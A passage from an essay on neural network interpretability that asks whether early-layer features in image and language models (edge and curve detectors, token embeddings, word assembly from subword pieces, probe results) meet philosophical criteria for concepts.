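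*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen units in this layer that detect something with no everyday name. They respond where fine detail on one side meets coarse or smooth texture on the other, for example where the feathers of a hummingbird's head meet a blurred background. They can also respond within a single object, such as at the border between an MP3 player's brushed metal and its shiny screen. Fine-texture units excite each detector on one side of its receptive field and inhibit it on the other, and coarse-texture units do the reverse. Tests with synthetic patterns confirmed that each detector responds most strongly to a limited range of orientations. The paper also reports similar units in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, in each case about a third of the way through the network.

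In the fifth layer, mixed3b, these units contribute to detectors for object boundaries. One detector for vertical boundaries has strong positive weights from high-low frequency detectors, whether the fine detail is on the left or the right. It also uses ordinary edges, colour contrasts and line endings. This makes it a better candidate than the made-up edge unit for the content "an object ends here", because its cues have little in common except that they tend to occur where objects end. One could test this reading by checking whether the detector responds less to the edge of a shadow on a plain wall, where the texture doesn't change.

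The fifth layer is the hardest to classify as low-level or high-level. It has crude detectors for very small heads and detectors for parted fur, probably in part because ImageNet has many dogs. But it also has units that respond to a spot of one colour surrounded by another, much like units two layers earlier. Some units seem to be rudimentary detectors for an animal's body part but still respond to many other things. One unit appears to detect whiskers that point left, although an automatic method that matches units to labels would match it most closely with cats.

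The researchers called their groups of units ad hoc. They suspected some of the groups were real but described many others as categories of convenience. They had looked at many units for only a few minutes, and they left open whether the groups reflect clusters in the network or are just useful to people.

### Testing a curve detector

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) examined ten of the fifth-layer units much more closely. Each responds to curves in a preferred orientation. Several of the experiments concern one unit, 3b:379, which is active in about 11 per cent of cases.

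Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the unit's activations. He separated curves in the preferred orientation from imperfect curves, curves more than 45 degrees off, and images without a curve. When the unit's activation was high, the image reliably contained a curve. Many of the images that activated the unit most showed clocks, but tracing the activation back to units in the previous layer indicated that the curves in these images caused it.

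Weak activations are much more common than strong ones, and most of the images that Cammarata would label as curves produce only a weak activation or none. So although the unit has good specificity, its sensitivity is less certain. Cammarata and colleagues attribute this partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves. When they weighted each activation by its size and frequency, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the unit's average output. Many of the remaining images seemed to contain subtle curves that the labeller had missed, but this judgment relies partly on visualisations made with the same network.

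Tests with drawn curves are more convincing because the researchers could vary one property at a time. The best drawings raised the activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Colour and brightness made little difference, and the detectors responded to curves with a wide range of radii, but orientation mattered a great deal. Straight lines and angles also activated a detector, though less strongly, when part of them lined up with the curve it responds to most.

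In the same tests, barely visible changes in a drawing could shift the activation by several standard deviations. The detectors are thus invariant to properties people would name, such as colour, but sensitive to differences people hardly notice. Invariance to colour doesn't guarantee that a detector groups images as a person with the concept of a curve would.

The researchers also understood the mechanism well enough to build curve detectors by setting the weights by hand. *Curve Circuits* (2021) compares these with InceptionV1's curve detectors, and the two sets responded similarly to drawn curves over a range of orientations and radii. A few layers of explicit arithmetic can therefore produce roughly this degree of selectivity and invariance.

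One layer later, the distinction is less clear, and Cammarata and colleagues consider it a judgement call whether units represent shapes or objects. Unit 4a:406 first looked like a detector for upward-facing curves that also responded, oddly, to two other angles. Photographs then suggested that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. The researchers think it is better described as a detector for tilted circles in three dimensions.

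### Features that single units hide

The ten curve detectors leave gaps in the range of orientations. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same five layers and found features for some of the missing orientations. These features are directions across several units, so the search through single units had missed them.

The SAEs also separated responses that single units mix together. One second-layer unit that the catalogue had left unclassified contributed to features for brightness gradients, colour contrasts and complex Gabor patterns. A fifth-layer unit had seemed to detect boundaries with a preference for fur on one side. The SAE split its response into a general boundary feature and one for boundaries with fur.

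A third unit responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE represented it with three features, one for each orientation and one for both. When Gorton trained SAEs with a stronger sparsity penalty, the combined feature weakened and the two single-orientation features strengthened. This suggests that the combined feature was at least partly a product of the SAE. It also means that the list of features depends on a setting the researcher chooses.

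Gorton describes the work as a very early report that relies on examples, and does not compare the trained InceptionV1 with an untrained one. The drawn curves are better evidence for the new curve features than labels alone would be. But the brightness-gradient feature could also exist in an untrained network.

It may even be unclear which layer a feature belongs to, and therefore whether it counts as early or late. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports examples of cross-layer superposition, in which units from different layers represent a feature together.

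### Patches in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches, often of 16 by 16 pixels, and treats each patch roughly as a language model treats a token. A learned matrix turns the patch's pixels into a vector, and the model adds a second vector that depends on the patch's position. Attention then moves information between patches.

For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on every layer of the residual stream in three such models. One model was trained on ImageNet labels, one (CLIP) on pairs of images and texts, and one (DINOv2) on images without labels. The researchers then described 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in total, and sorted them into categories such as line, colour, texture, object and position.

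The researchers first checked whether the features were easier to interpret than single units. For each layer, they mixed displays of features and units, 640 in all, and rated each display as interpretable (1), maybe interpretable (0.5) or not (0) without knowing which kind it was. Sixteen students who weren't specialists in interpretability followed the same procedure. Both groups rated features higher than units in every layer. Showing the most activating patches as well as whole pictures was important for early features, because they are often active in only one or a few patches of a picture.

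One feature in layer 0, the earliest in their numbering, responds to L-shaped corners. It is active when a corner lies within a patch, but not when the same corner is split across several. The patch borders are unrelated to what the picture shows, so the feature can treat two identical corners differently just because of where they fall. A convolutional filter has less of this problem because it moves across the picture in small steps. Kim and colleagues likewise find that the early features of vision transformers tend to be more tied to patches than those of convolutional networks.

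Other early features respond to a particular row, column or patch, regardless of what the picture shows there. They come from the position vectors that the model adds to the patches. A convolutional network's architecture builds in the arrangement of the pixels, but a vision transformer has to represent it in the same vectors that carry colours and lines.

Kim and colleagues found curve detectors in the second layer. When tested with drawn curves, each detector responded most strongly to a particular angle, and together they covered all angles. The steps leading to one curve feature in layer 3 resemble those in InceptionV1. Colour contrasts in layer 0 contribute to a line feature in layer 1, which contributes to a curve feature in layer 2 and then to the more complex one in layer 3. Boundaries may take more layers to compute. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) trained probes on a vision transformer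 and found that the probes read boundaries most accurately from layer 5, although this doesn't show that the model uses them there.

Layer 5 also has a feature that responds to the foreheads of various animals. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learns abstract representations that generalise. The patches that activate the feature vary in appearance, which is some evidence of invariance. But the researchers did not vary foreheads systematically, as they did with curves, so it is less clear what else would activate it.

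The raters found features in the middle layers hardest to interpret. Some of these seemed to represent the narrow space between two objects or a picture's vanishing point. If interpretability measured how conceptual a feature is, the early layers would be more conceptual than the middle ones, which hardly anyone believes. A patch of green is easy to describe because it is simple, while the space between two objects is harder partly because we have no common word for it.

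### Evidence from circuits and neighbours

Kim and colleagues also estimated which features affect the model's answer. Starting from the score for a class, they worked backwards through the layers and kept the features with the largest estimated effects on those already selected. In one street-sign picture, this produced features described as a stripe pattern in layer 0, diagonal lines in layer 1, curves in layer 2, and letters and numerals from layer 3 onwards. All of them were responses to the writing on the sign. (The model went on to classify the picture as a traffic light.)

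Averaged over circuits of different sizes, the selected features preserved 94 per cent of the ImageNet-trained model's score for a class, compared with 30 per cent for randomly chosen features. For DINOv2 and CLIP the figures were 85 and 82 per cent, against about 27 per cent for random choices. When the researchers ablated a circuit's features in one layer of the ImageNet-trained model, the activations of the circuit's features in later layers fell by about 55 per cent on average, compared with 36 per cent for random circuits. These results are much better evidence that the network uses these features than a label is, though the averages cover all layers and don't isolate the earliest ones.

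The descriptions are less reliable. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that manual annotation is subjective. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) warn in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* that SAEs for vision models can also split one property across several features or combine several properties in one. The ratings don't include an untrained model for comparison.

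Two newer studies both find low-level visual properties in early layers. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) trained SAEs on a larger version of CLIP and found mainly positions, colours and simple textures in its early layers. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) compares whole activation vectors instead of selecting individual features. It grouped 900 images into nine categories based on low-level properties such as colour warmth. In the early layers of every model, more than 48 per cent of an image's nearest neighbours shared its category. If the categories are of equal size and don't overlap, chance would give about 11 per cent.

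### Three features and the four criteria

An edge filter from the first layer of InceptionV1, a curve detector from the fifth and a small-head detector from the same layer do quite differently on the four criteria:

| | Edge filter | Curve detector | Small-head detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | Partial; calculated from the weights | Good at high activations; measured | Probable; inferred from images and weights |
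| Invariance | To overall brightness; calculated | To colour, brightness and much variation in radius; measured | Some likely; inferred |
| Recombination | With positions; follows from convolution | With positions; follows from convolution | With positions; follows from convolution |
| Inferential role | None shown | None shown | None shown |

The edge filter is only partly selective because its activation grows with contrast. The filter (−1, +1) gives 5 on the pixels (0, 5) and 10 on (0, 10). In a larger filter, a faint edge in the preferred orientation can produce the same activation as a strong edge in a slightly different one, so a single activation doesn't identify the orientation. Comparing it with the activations of other filters could resolve the ambiguity.

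The small-head detector has the least evidence behind it of the three, although its name sounds the most like a concept. Nobody seems to have tested it with drawings that vary a head's size, angle and species, as Cammarata and colleagues did for the properties of curves. The variety of animals in ImageNet makes its invariance a reasonable guess, but even its description as a small-head detector includes the caveat that it is crude.

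All three features can combine with different positions because a convolutional layer applies the same weights everywhere. If the first layer can detect a vertical edge in one place and a horizontal edge in another, it can also detect them with their positions swapped. This has the form that Evans's Generality Constraint requires, if we treat places as the objects and orientations as their properties. The layer also avoids the problem with adding the directions for a red square and a blue circle, because its output maps represent each place separately.

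But this ability comes from the architecture, so an untrained network has it too. If systematic recombination were enough for concepts, a first layer with random weights would have concepts of whatever its filters happen to pick out. Camp avoids this result by also requiring that a creature can represent things it isn't currently confronting. None of the three features meets that requirement in an ordinary classifier, because the activations depend entirely on the current picture. The network can't consider where a curve might have been, even though it can respond mistakenly to a curve that isn't there.

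The connections between layers come closest to inference here. A change from fine to coarse texture raises the activation of a boundary detector, much as evidence supports a conclusion. According to *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, such a change can also lower the activation of an object detector if it occurs where the object should be continuous, much as evidence counts against a conclusion. Both effects are fixed steps in the network's arithmetic, like the tomato sorter's correction for a reddish bulb.

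## The first layers of language models

An image network receives a photograph of a dog as thousands of brightness values, none of which indicates a dog by itself, whereas a language model receives the sentence "The dog barked" as a few tokens, one of which is probably "dog". English speakers use that word to express a concept, so a language model's input can look more conceptual than anything its first layers compute.

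But the concept belongs to the people who wrote the text. The model receives only an ID for "dog". Many other words are split into pieces that mean nothing on their own, and the model's early layers have to rejoin them.

### What an embedding contains

The vector that enters GPT-2's first block depends only on the token and its position in the text. Since token IDs contain no relations between words, any similarity between the vectors for "dog" and "puppy" comes from training. Such similarities seem to be extensive, since Nalagatla and colleagues could detect categories such as animals and professions from the signs of the numbers in an embedding.

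Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, provide some concrete examples. They searched 3.9 million SAE features from six language models for "single-token features", which respond almost only to one word. Their strict definition looks at the 20 tokens that activate a feature most. The highest activation $v_1$ has to be well above the second highest $v_2$:

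$$\frac{v_1-v_2}{v_1}\ge 0.3$$

At least 60 per cent of the 20 tokens must also be forms of the same word, and the top token must be a complete word. (In practice it has to begin with a space, which is also true of fragments that start a word.) Despite their name, these features usually respond to several related tokens. Here are four from layer 0 of GPT-2 Small:

| Feature | Other tokens that activate it strongly |
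|---|---|
| follow | Follow, follows, followed, following |
| Egyptian | Egypt, Egyptians, egyptian |
| triangle | triangles, Triangle, triangular |
| Parks | parks, Park, parking, Recreation |

The "Parks" feature mixes words that often occur in the same contexts as "parks", such as "Recreation", with words that only look similar, such as "Parking", which has little to do with parks.

Cho and colleagues found 91 per cent of GPT-2 Small's single-token features in layer 0. Neuronpedia's *0-RES-JB*, the public page for the layer 0 SAE, gives its location as the residual stream before the first block. Layer 0 is therefore the token embedding plus a position vector, before any attention or MLP computation. The concentration of single-token features there is unsurprising, because each vector represents only one token and its position. Cho and colleagues also count it as validation that the directions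 of these features align well with the embeddings of their tokens, but this adds little for the same reason.

Very few features meet the strict definition, even in layer 0, where 331 of 24,576 do. Across all twelve layers, 364 of 294,912 do, or 0.12 per cent. (The paper gives 1.48 per cent because it divides the total from all layers by the number of features in one layer.) The count depends heavily on the definition. 4,227 features qualify without the complete-word condition.

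A feature for one token doesn't require training, since Heap and colleagues found such features in random networks too. Grouping "follow" with "followed" does, because with random embeddings "follow" would be no closer to "followed" than to "triangle", except by chance. The random networks lacked features that respond to different tokens with something in common, and these groupings are a modest example of such features. They also exist before the first layer has computed anything, which counts against the idea that a language model starts from raw material and organises it later. Only the token ID is unorganised, and the model immediately replaces it with a vector from the trained embedding table.

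### What the first block changes

Cho and colleagues also compared the directions of features in neighbouring layers. In GPT-2, 86.8 per cent of layer-0 features had no counterpart in layer 1 with a cosine similarity of at least 0.3. From layer 1 to layer 2, only 16.0 per cent lacked one. Layer 0 is the embedding, so the large change measures the effect of the first block.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that some features fail to match even between two SAEs trained on the same layer. That can't be the main explanation here, because far more than 16 per cent would then lack a match at the next step. But we can't tell from the size of the change what kind of change it is, since the first block's MLP could give every token a new vector without using any context.

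GPT-2's pattern does not fully hold in newer models. For Gemma-2-2B, Cho and colleagues used SAEs from *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a public collection that covers every layer of Google's smaller Gemma 2 models. Only 3 per cent of the single-token features were in layer 0, although 82.8 per cent of layer 0's features again had no close match in layer 1. The layer 0 figures for the two models are hard to compare because Cho and colleagues identified the Gemma features by a different method, and layer 0 of these SAEs may not be the embedding.

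### Deleting a token feature

To test whether models use single-token features, Cho and colleagues removed them one at a time and measured the logit of the corresponding token, the score a model gives a token before it turns scores into probabilities. In 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer, removing these features lowered the logit significantly more than removing comparable random features. The 208 combinations don't include GPT-2, which they tested at only one layer. For GPT-2, they also selected the features differently, by how closely a feature's direction matched the embedding of one token.

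The result is weaker for early layers than the total suggests. In Gemma-3-1B, none of the first four layers showed a significant effect with either kind of SAE tested. In Gemma-2-2B with the Gemma Scope SAEs, the average drop was 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last quarter. A drop of 0.020 makes a token about 2 per cent less likely relative to the alternatives, and a drop of 0.262 about 23 per cent.

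Cho and colleagues found that deleting an early feature caused between 4 and 16 times as much total disruption in the layers between the feature and the output as deleting a late one. They suggest that early features support later processing while late ones shape the output directly. This is plausible, but an early feature also has more layers after it where disruption can show up.

The effects depend a lot on the SAE. When two families of SAE found features for the same tokens in the same Gemma models, deleting one family's features disrupted later layers nearly twice as much as deleting the other's. Agreement was high for tokens from code and mathematics and low for function words such as "the" and "of". With a third family, LlamaScope, the model's ranking of the deleted token barely changed at that layer for 96 to 98 per cent of features, compared with 62 to 71 per cent for Gemma Scope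 on the Gemma 2 models. But the LlamaScope SAEs belong to different language models, which may explain part of the difference.

A language model needs to keep track of which words it has received, so if deleting a "follow" feature has no effect, other features probably carry the same information.

### Words in pieces

Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, receives "northeastern" as the four tokens "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of them means north or east, and "he" and "astern" could mislead because they are words with other meanings. Early layers assemble such fragments into representations of whole words, a process researchers call detokenization.

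*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) describes an early sign of this process. Feucht and colleagues trained probes to identify the current token and the ones just before it from the vector at each position. At the last token of a multi-token word or a name such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy fell sharply in the early layers, even for the current token, but it didn't at other tokens. They call this "erasure" and suggest that the model overwrites information about the individual tokens once it has represented the whole word or name.

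The probes could fail because some block writes a vector that cancels the embedding of "astern" in the residual stream. Because they were trained on ordinary text, they would also fail if the model stored the same information in an unusual direction at the ends of words. Feucht and colleagues then used erasure to list the units in a model's implicit vocabulary. For Llama-2-7B on Wikipedia text, only 44.9 per cent of the sequences they recovered were multi-token words or names, and they missed nearly all of the multi-token words in the articles. Erasure seems to be real, but it isn't a reliable guide to what the model treats as one word.

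Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) provide stronger evidence in *From Tokens to Words*. They tested whether the last piece of a word comes to represent the whole word. They took 10,000 English words that Llama-2-7B receives in several pieces, and made nonwords by shuffling the pieces while keeping endings at the end. They then used a simple classifier to tell words from nonwords based on the vector for the last piece. Its accuracy was close to chance in the first layers, rose quickly between layers 2 and 6, and reached 89 per cent at layer 13. With the vector for the second-to-last piece, accuracy reached only 61 per cent, so most of the difference between words and nonwords appears once the word is complete.

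They also split words that the tokenizer would have kept whole, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". By layer 15, the vector at the last piece was closest to the original word's embedding in over 80 per cent of cases. When they introduced a typing error instead, the vector matched the correctly spelled word in about 40 per cent of cases.

Words that are normally split into pieces have no embedding of their own to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues took the vector at the last piece and inserted it as a single input into a prompt to repeat a word twice. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote the whole word 64 per cent of the time, although it had never received such a vector as input in training. For 22.6 per cent of the words, no layer's vector produced the word.

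### How two pieces become a word

These experiments show that assembly happens, but they give less evidence about which parts of the model do it. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) investigated this with activation patching, mainly in Llama-2-7B. They number layers from 0, so layer 1 is the second block.

The word "table" can enter the model as one token or as "ta" and "ble". This gives the researchers something to compare the assembled word with. Let $u$ be the vector at the last piece of the split word in layer 30 of 32, and $v$ the vector in the same layer when the word enters as a single token. Busigin and Pinter define a split's canonicity as the cosine similarity of the two:

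$$\text{canonicity}=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Canonicity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. High canonicity also predicts similar behaviour: the model's top guess for the next token was the same as for the whole word in 78 per cent of cases among the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, compared with 24 per cent among the lowest fifth.

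When "advanced" is split into "ad" and "vanced", the model predicts continuations such as "technology", much as it does after the whole word. When it is split into "advance" and "d", the model predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". The second split fails even though it follows English grammar, with the verb in one piece and most of the ending in the other. Similarly, splitting "shown" into "sh" and "own" works, but splitting it into "show" and "n" doesn't.

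So the early layers don't assemble words the way a linguist would analyze them. How strongly the last piece suggests a particular word may matter more. Few words end in "vanced", whereas many end in "d" or "n", and in four of the paper's six examples of failed splits, the last piece is a single letter. The other two ("ge" and "nder", "cr" and "ied") don't fit this explanation as well.

To separate the roles of attention and the MLP, Busigin and Pinter formed pairs of a successful and a failed split that share one piece:

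- "po" + "or" works (canonicity 0.91) and "err" + "or" fails (0.48). The last piece is the same, so any difference at that position has to come from the earlier piece, by way of attention.
- "fo" + "lder" works (0.94) and "fo" + "od" fails (0.51). The earlier piece is the same, so attention has roughly the same information to bring over, and the difference lies mainly in what the model does with the last piece.

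They collected more than 6,000 pairs of each sort. In the pairs like "poor" and "error", they copied the output of the layer-1 attention block at the last piece from the successful run into the failed one, and checked whether the result now resembled "poor". On average, similarity to the successful word rose from 0.44 to 0.69, while the successful split itself scored 0.91. The patch therefore closed

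$$\frac{0.69-0.44}{0.91-0.44}\approx 53\%$$

of the gap, more than patching any other single component in any layer. Patching components before layer 1 had no effect.

Attention also carries information between neighbouring words, so the effect might not be specific to fragments. To check, Busigin and Pinter ran the same test on ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat". On a measure that suits both cases, the patch closed 6.2 per cent of the gap for whole words and 50.8 per cent for split ones. The patch also made the model's top prediction match the one for the successful word more often, in 27.6 per cent of cases, up from 3.5 per cent. A patch from an unrelated word made almost no difference.

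In pairs like "folder" and "food", patching the attention output closed only 1 per cent of the gap, but patching the output of the layer-1 MLP closed 53 per cent. Attention thus brings over information about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the last piece. Three of attention's parallel units (attention heads) account for most of this transfer, and the vectors they add bear very little resemblance to the finished word, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.053 to the whole word's embedding.

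Busigin and Pinter then reject an idea from Kaplan and colleagues, that the MLP retrieves finished words from a kind of internal lexicon. When they multiplied the MLP's output by a factor between 0 and 1, canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95, with no threshold at which the word suddenly appeared. This doesn't seem decisive, because if the MLP did look up a stored vector for "table", scaling that vector afterward would also have a smooth effect. A better test would scale the signal from attention before it enters the MLP and check whether the MLP's output changes gradually or jumps.

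The two papers also seem to disagree about when a word is complete because they use different measures. In Busigin and Pinter's experiments, copying the whole residual stream at the word's last piece closes 80 per cent of the gap by layer 2. Kaplan and colleagues find that the match with the word's original embedding peaks around layer 15. By layer 2 the vector contains enough information for later layers to reach the right result, but it doesn't have to resemble the word's embedding yet.

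### Longer words and other models

Models need somewhat more layers to assemble words split into more pieces. Busigin and Pinter split single-token words into up to six pieces, in pairs that differed only in the first piece. Two-piece words reached the 80 per cent mark by layer 2 and six-piece words by layer 6. The third piece added about three layers, and each further piece added less than one.

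The pieces in the middle pass information along. When the researchers corrupted the vector at a middle piece of a successful word, canonicity at the end dropped, but only within a window of two or three layers. This window was roughly one layer later for each piece further along. Corrupting all the middle pieces at once reduced canonicity by more than the sum of the separate drops, so the pieces are partly redundant.

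The same division of labour appeared in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested, from eight families, and took place mostly in the first 6 to 30 per cent of the layers. How quickly it happened depended on how the model represents position. Models whose attention has direct access to the distance between two tokens needed 1 to 5 layers for two-piece words. Models that add a learned vector for each absolute position, such as GPT-2, needed 5 to 10. GPT-J and GPT-Neo share a tokenizer and training data, but GPT-J, which uses relative position, needed one layer and GPT-Neo needed five, though GPT-J is also several times larger. Busigin and Pinter suggest that relative positions make it easier for attention to pick out the previous token, but they haven't tested this.

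They studied only English words that have a single-token form, because canonicity is measured against that form. Rare words, technical terms and most unusual names don't have one, and these are the words for which assembly matters most. Kaplan and colleagues' repetition test covers such words, and its result (64 per cent at best) suggests that assembly often works for them too. It is still unknown whether layer 1 assembles them in the same way.

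### Inflection and function words

Besides joining fragments, early layers may sort words by grammar. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained probes on every layer of 25 models, in six languages, to identify a word's lexeme (that "walked" is a form of "walk") and its inflection (that "walked" is in the past tense). In English, linear probes identified the lexeme with 0.8 to 1.0 accuracy in the first layers and less accurately in later ones. Their accuracy for inflection stayed near 0.9 or above in almost all layers.

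Li and Subramani also trained the same probes on labels assigned at random to each word form, and the probes learned these about as well as the real lexemes. The early accuracy for lexemes therefore shows that early vectors identify each word form, as we would expect from the embedding, but it doesn't show whether they group "walk" with "walked". The "follow" feature suggests that some do. For inflection, the probes scored 0.4 to 0.6 higher on the real labels than on the random ones, so the vectors do seem to group past-tense forms in a way that a probe can use.

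Li and Subramani's results call for caution for two reasons. First, when a word was split into several tokens, they used the vector at the last token, which in English is sometimes the ending itself. A probe could then succeed by associating the token "ed" with the past tense, which would show little. Second, adding a vector for "-ing" minus "-ed" easily turned past tenses into "-ing" forms, but this was measured with the probe, not the model's own output. The experiment therefore shows that inflection corresponds to a simple direction, but not that later layers use it.

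Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026), in *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, study the lengths of vectors instead of using probes. For each token in a passage, they measure how closely the other tokens' vectors point in its direction, and check whether this predicts how long those vectors are. They call the token a repelling magnet if vectors that point the same way tend to be shorter, and an attracting magnet if they tend to be longer. The names are figurative, since the method finds a correlation and not a force.

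The experiment used 100 paragraphs and five models, from BERT to Llama-3.2-3B. In the early layers, the repelling words were overwhelmingly function words such as "the" and "was". The correlation between magnet strength and whether a word was a function or content word reached 0.8, then declined with depth. The models were given no labels for function words, so this regularity is striking. But function words are also the most frequent words in English, so the geometry might reflect frequency rather than grammar. Comparing rare function words, such as "notwithstanding", with very common nouns would help separate the two.

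Liu and colleagues also replaced the strong early repelling vectors in BERT with zeros. Accuracy at labelling parts of speech fell from 91 per cent to below 10 per cent, while performance on tasks that depend more on meaning fell only slightly. The distinction therefore matters for grammar in at least one model. However, BERT is much older and smaller than current language models, and zeroing a token's vector removes everything about the token, not just its part in this pattern.

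### A token and a word on the four criteria

The "follow" feature in GPT-2's embedding and the vector that Llama-2-7B builds from "ta" and "ble" make a fair comparison with the edge filter and the curve detector:

| | Token feature ("follow") | Assembled word ("ta" + "ble") |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | High for forms of one word; measured | Good when assembly succeeds; measured |
| Invariance | To capitals and some inflections; seen in examples | To many ways of splitting a word and some misspellings; measured |
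| Recombination | With positions and other tokens; follows from the architecture | Later layers can use the vector in a new prompt; measured on similar words |
| Inferential role | None shown | None shown |

Both are selective for words, which is different from being selective for their meanings. The embedding's feature for the token "bank" is the same whether the text is about rivers or money. Combining tokens into words doesn't necessarily change this. A person can recognise "photoperiodism" as a word they have seen before, however it is printed, without knowing what it means. The model's ability to treat "ta" and "ble" like "table" may be similar, closer to hearing an "r" in different voices than to having the concept of a table.

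The assembled word recombines better than any feature in the first layers of an image network. Kaplan and colleagues moved the finished vector into a different text, and later layers could still use it to repeat the word. That is an easy task, but they also added such vectors to the model's vocabulary as new entries, and the model then predicted ordinary text about as well as before. The vector therefore seems to be a reusable unit. Unlike the edge filter's recombination with positions, this reuse depends on the later layers being trained, because those of a random network couldn't use the vector.

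Camp's further condition is that a creature can represent things it isn't currently confronting. Whether an early feature for "lime" meets this condition depends on whether it represents the fruit or the word. A model that receives only text never encounters a lime, so a feature for the fruit would always represent something absent and would meet the condition too easily. A feature for the word would fail, because it is active only when the text contains the word, which makes it as dependent on its stimulus as an edge filter. The evidence from the early layers favors the second reading, since nearly everything researchers have measured there concerns which word is present and what form it has.

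Neither feature has been shown to play an inferential role. The model predicts "technology" after "advanced", but people often write the words in that order, and a model could learn this pattern without drawing any inference from either word. To demonstrate an inferential role, someone would have to change an early word representation and find that the conclusions the model draws from the word also change, including in sentences where the usual word associations favor the opposite conclusion.

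## Whether features grow steadily more abstract with depth

If the first layers of a language model mostly represent words, later layers presumably add whatever the model represents about the things those words refer to. The textbook account, in which features progress from edges to parts to objects, is the stronger claim that each layer's features are more abstract than the previous layer's, all the way to the output. If that were true, a feature's layer number would be a fair guide to how conceptual it is, and we could conclude from position alone that first-layer features are the least conceptual.

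Researchers can't measure abstraction directly, so they use proxies, such as how accurately a probe can predict a high-level property from each layer, how many different tokens activate a feature, or how many dimensions a layer's vectors occupy. Any of these can rise with depth for reasons unrelated to abstraction.

### Probe accuracy and its control

To see how a property develops with depth, researchers train a separate probe on each layer and plot its accuracy. But a probe can succeed by memorising which words go with which labels. Li and Subramani's random labels guard against this, a check that John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Each word has one arbitrary label, so that "dog" might always be a 3 and "run" always a 7. Hewitt and Liang's measure is

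$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on real labels}-\text{accuracy on arbitrary labels}$$

Selectivity here is a property of a probe, unrelated to the criterion of the same name. A probe that scores 0.95 on parts of speech and 0.90 on arbitrary labels has a selectivity of only 0.05, so its high accuracy is weak evidence of how the layer represents grammar. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can change which one looks best. In ELMo, an older language model, first-layer probes identified parts of speech slightly more accurately than second-layer probes, but the second-layer probes were considerably more selective.

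A study of drug names shows how misleading uncorrected probe accuracy can be. In *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Khwaja, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two Llama-based models to tell "adrenergic alpha-agonists", drugs that stimulate a certain receptor, from "adrenergic alpha-antagonists", which block it. When they summed the vectors for all the tokens in the group's name, the probes were almost perfect at every layer, and perfect even on the embeddings, before the first layer. Khwaja and colleagues conclude that the embeddings already encode the meaning of drug groups. If so, abstraction would hardly need to rise with depth.

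But each probe had only two names to tell apart. Llama models don't add position vectors to their embeddings, so the sum is essentially the same every time a name occurs, and the probe just has to separate two points. It could separate "kitchen table" from "garden shed" equally well. Assigning the two different labels arbitrarily could at most swap them, so the probe would be just as accurate and its selectivity would be zero.

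Probes on single tokens did much worse, which Khwaja and colleagues take as a sign that the meaning is spread across several tokens. A simpler explanation is that both names start with "adrenergic alpha-". Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vectors for those shared tokens can't reflect which ending follows.

They also used activation patching, and found that copying the vectors for a drug group's name from one prompt into another affected the answer when done in roughly the first ten of 32 layers. At the start of the first layer, this amounts to changing the words in the prompt, so an effect is expected. The result shows how many layers attention takes to move enough information away from the name that patching it no longer affects the answer, which doesn't show that the early layers store pharmacological knowledge.

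### Early probes for the causes of jealousy

In April 2026, Shou and Guan published *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, a study of jealousy in which they found high accuracy in early layers but distrusted it. They looked for two factors that psychologists associate with jealousy: another person's superiority, and how much the field matters to the person who falls short. They embedded pairs of short stories in a question about one factor. In one pair, the narrator sings off-key at a talent show, and the next performer either amazes the audience or forgets the words.

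For each layer, the probe was the difference between the average vectors for the two kinds of story. It classified a new pair correctly if the story with the superior rival lay further along this direction, so guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. Across eight models, accuracy fluctuated in the early layers, rose in the middle and settled near 100 per cent in the mid-to-late layers. Probes for some factors were also highly accurate in very early layers, but they did poorly when Shou and Guan applied them to later ones. They suspect that the early probes relied on superficial cues such as sentence length.

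That is plausible, but the transfer test can't confirm it, because the early probe would also fail if the model represented the same factor in different directions at early and later layers. Testing the early probe at its own layer, on new stories matched for length, would distinguish the two explanations.

Another reason early accuracy is generally poor is that Shou and Guan read the vectors at the last token of the prompt, after words such as "The level of advantage is". This token is the same for every story, so its embedding contains no information about the rival, and attention takes some layers to bring that information over. The rising curve therefore partly shows when information about the story reaches the last token.

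Their steering experiments give better evidence about whether the models use these factors. Pushing the residual stream along a factor's direction in early layers had erratic effects on the models' jealousy ratings. In Gemma-3-12B, the effects were consistent from layer 23 onward, about halfway through the model, while pushing along a direction for the day of the week had little effect at any depth they considered reliable.

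### How many tokens activate a feature

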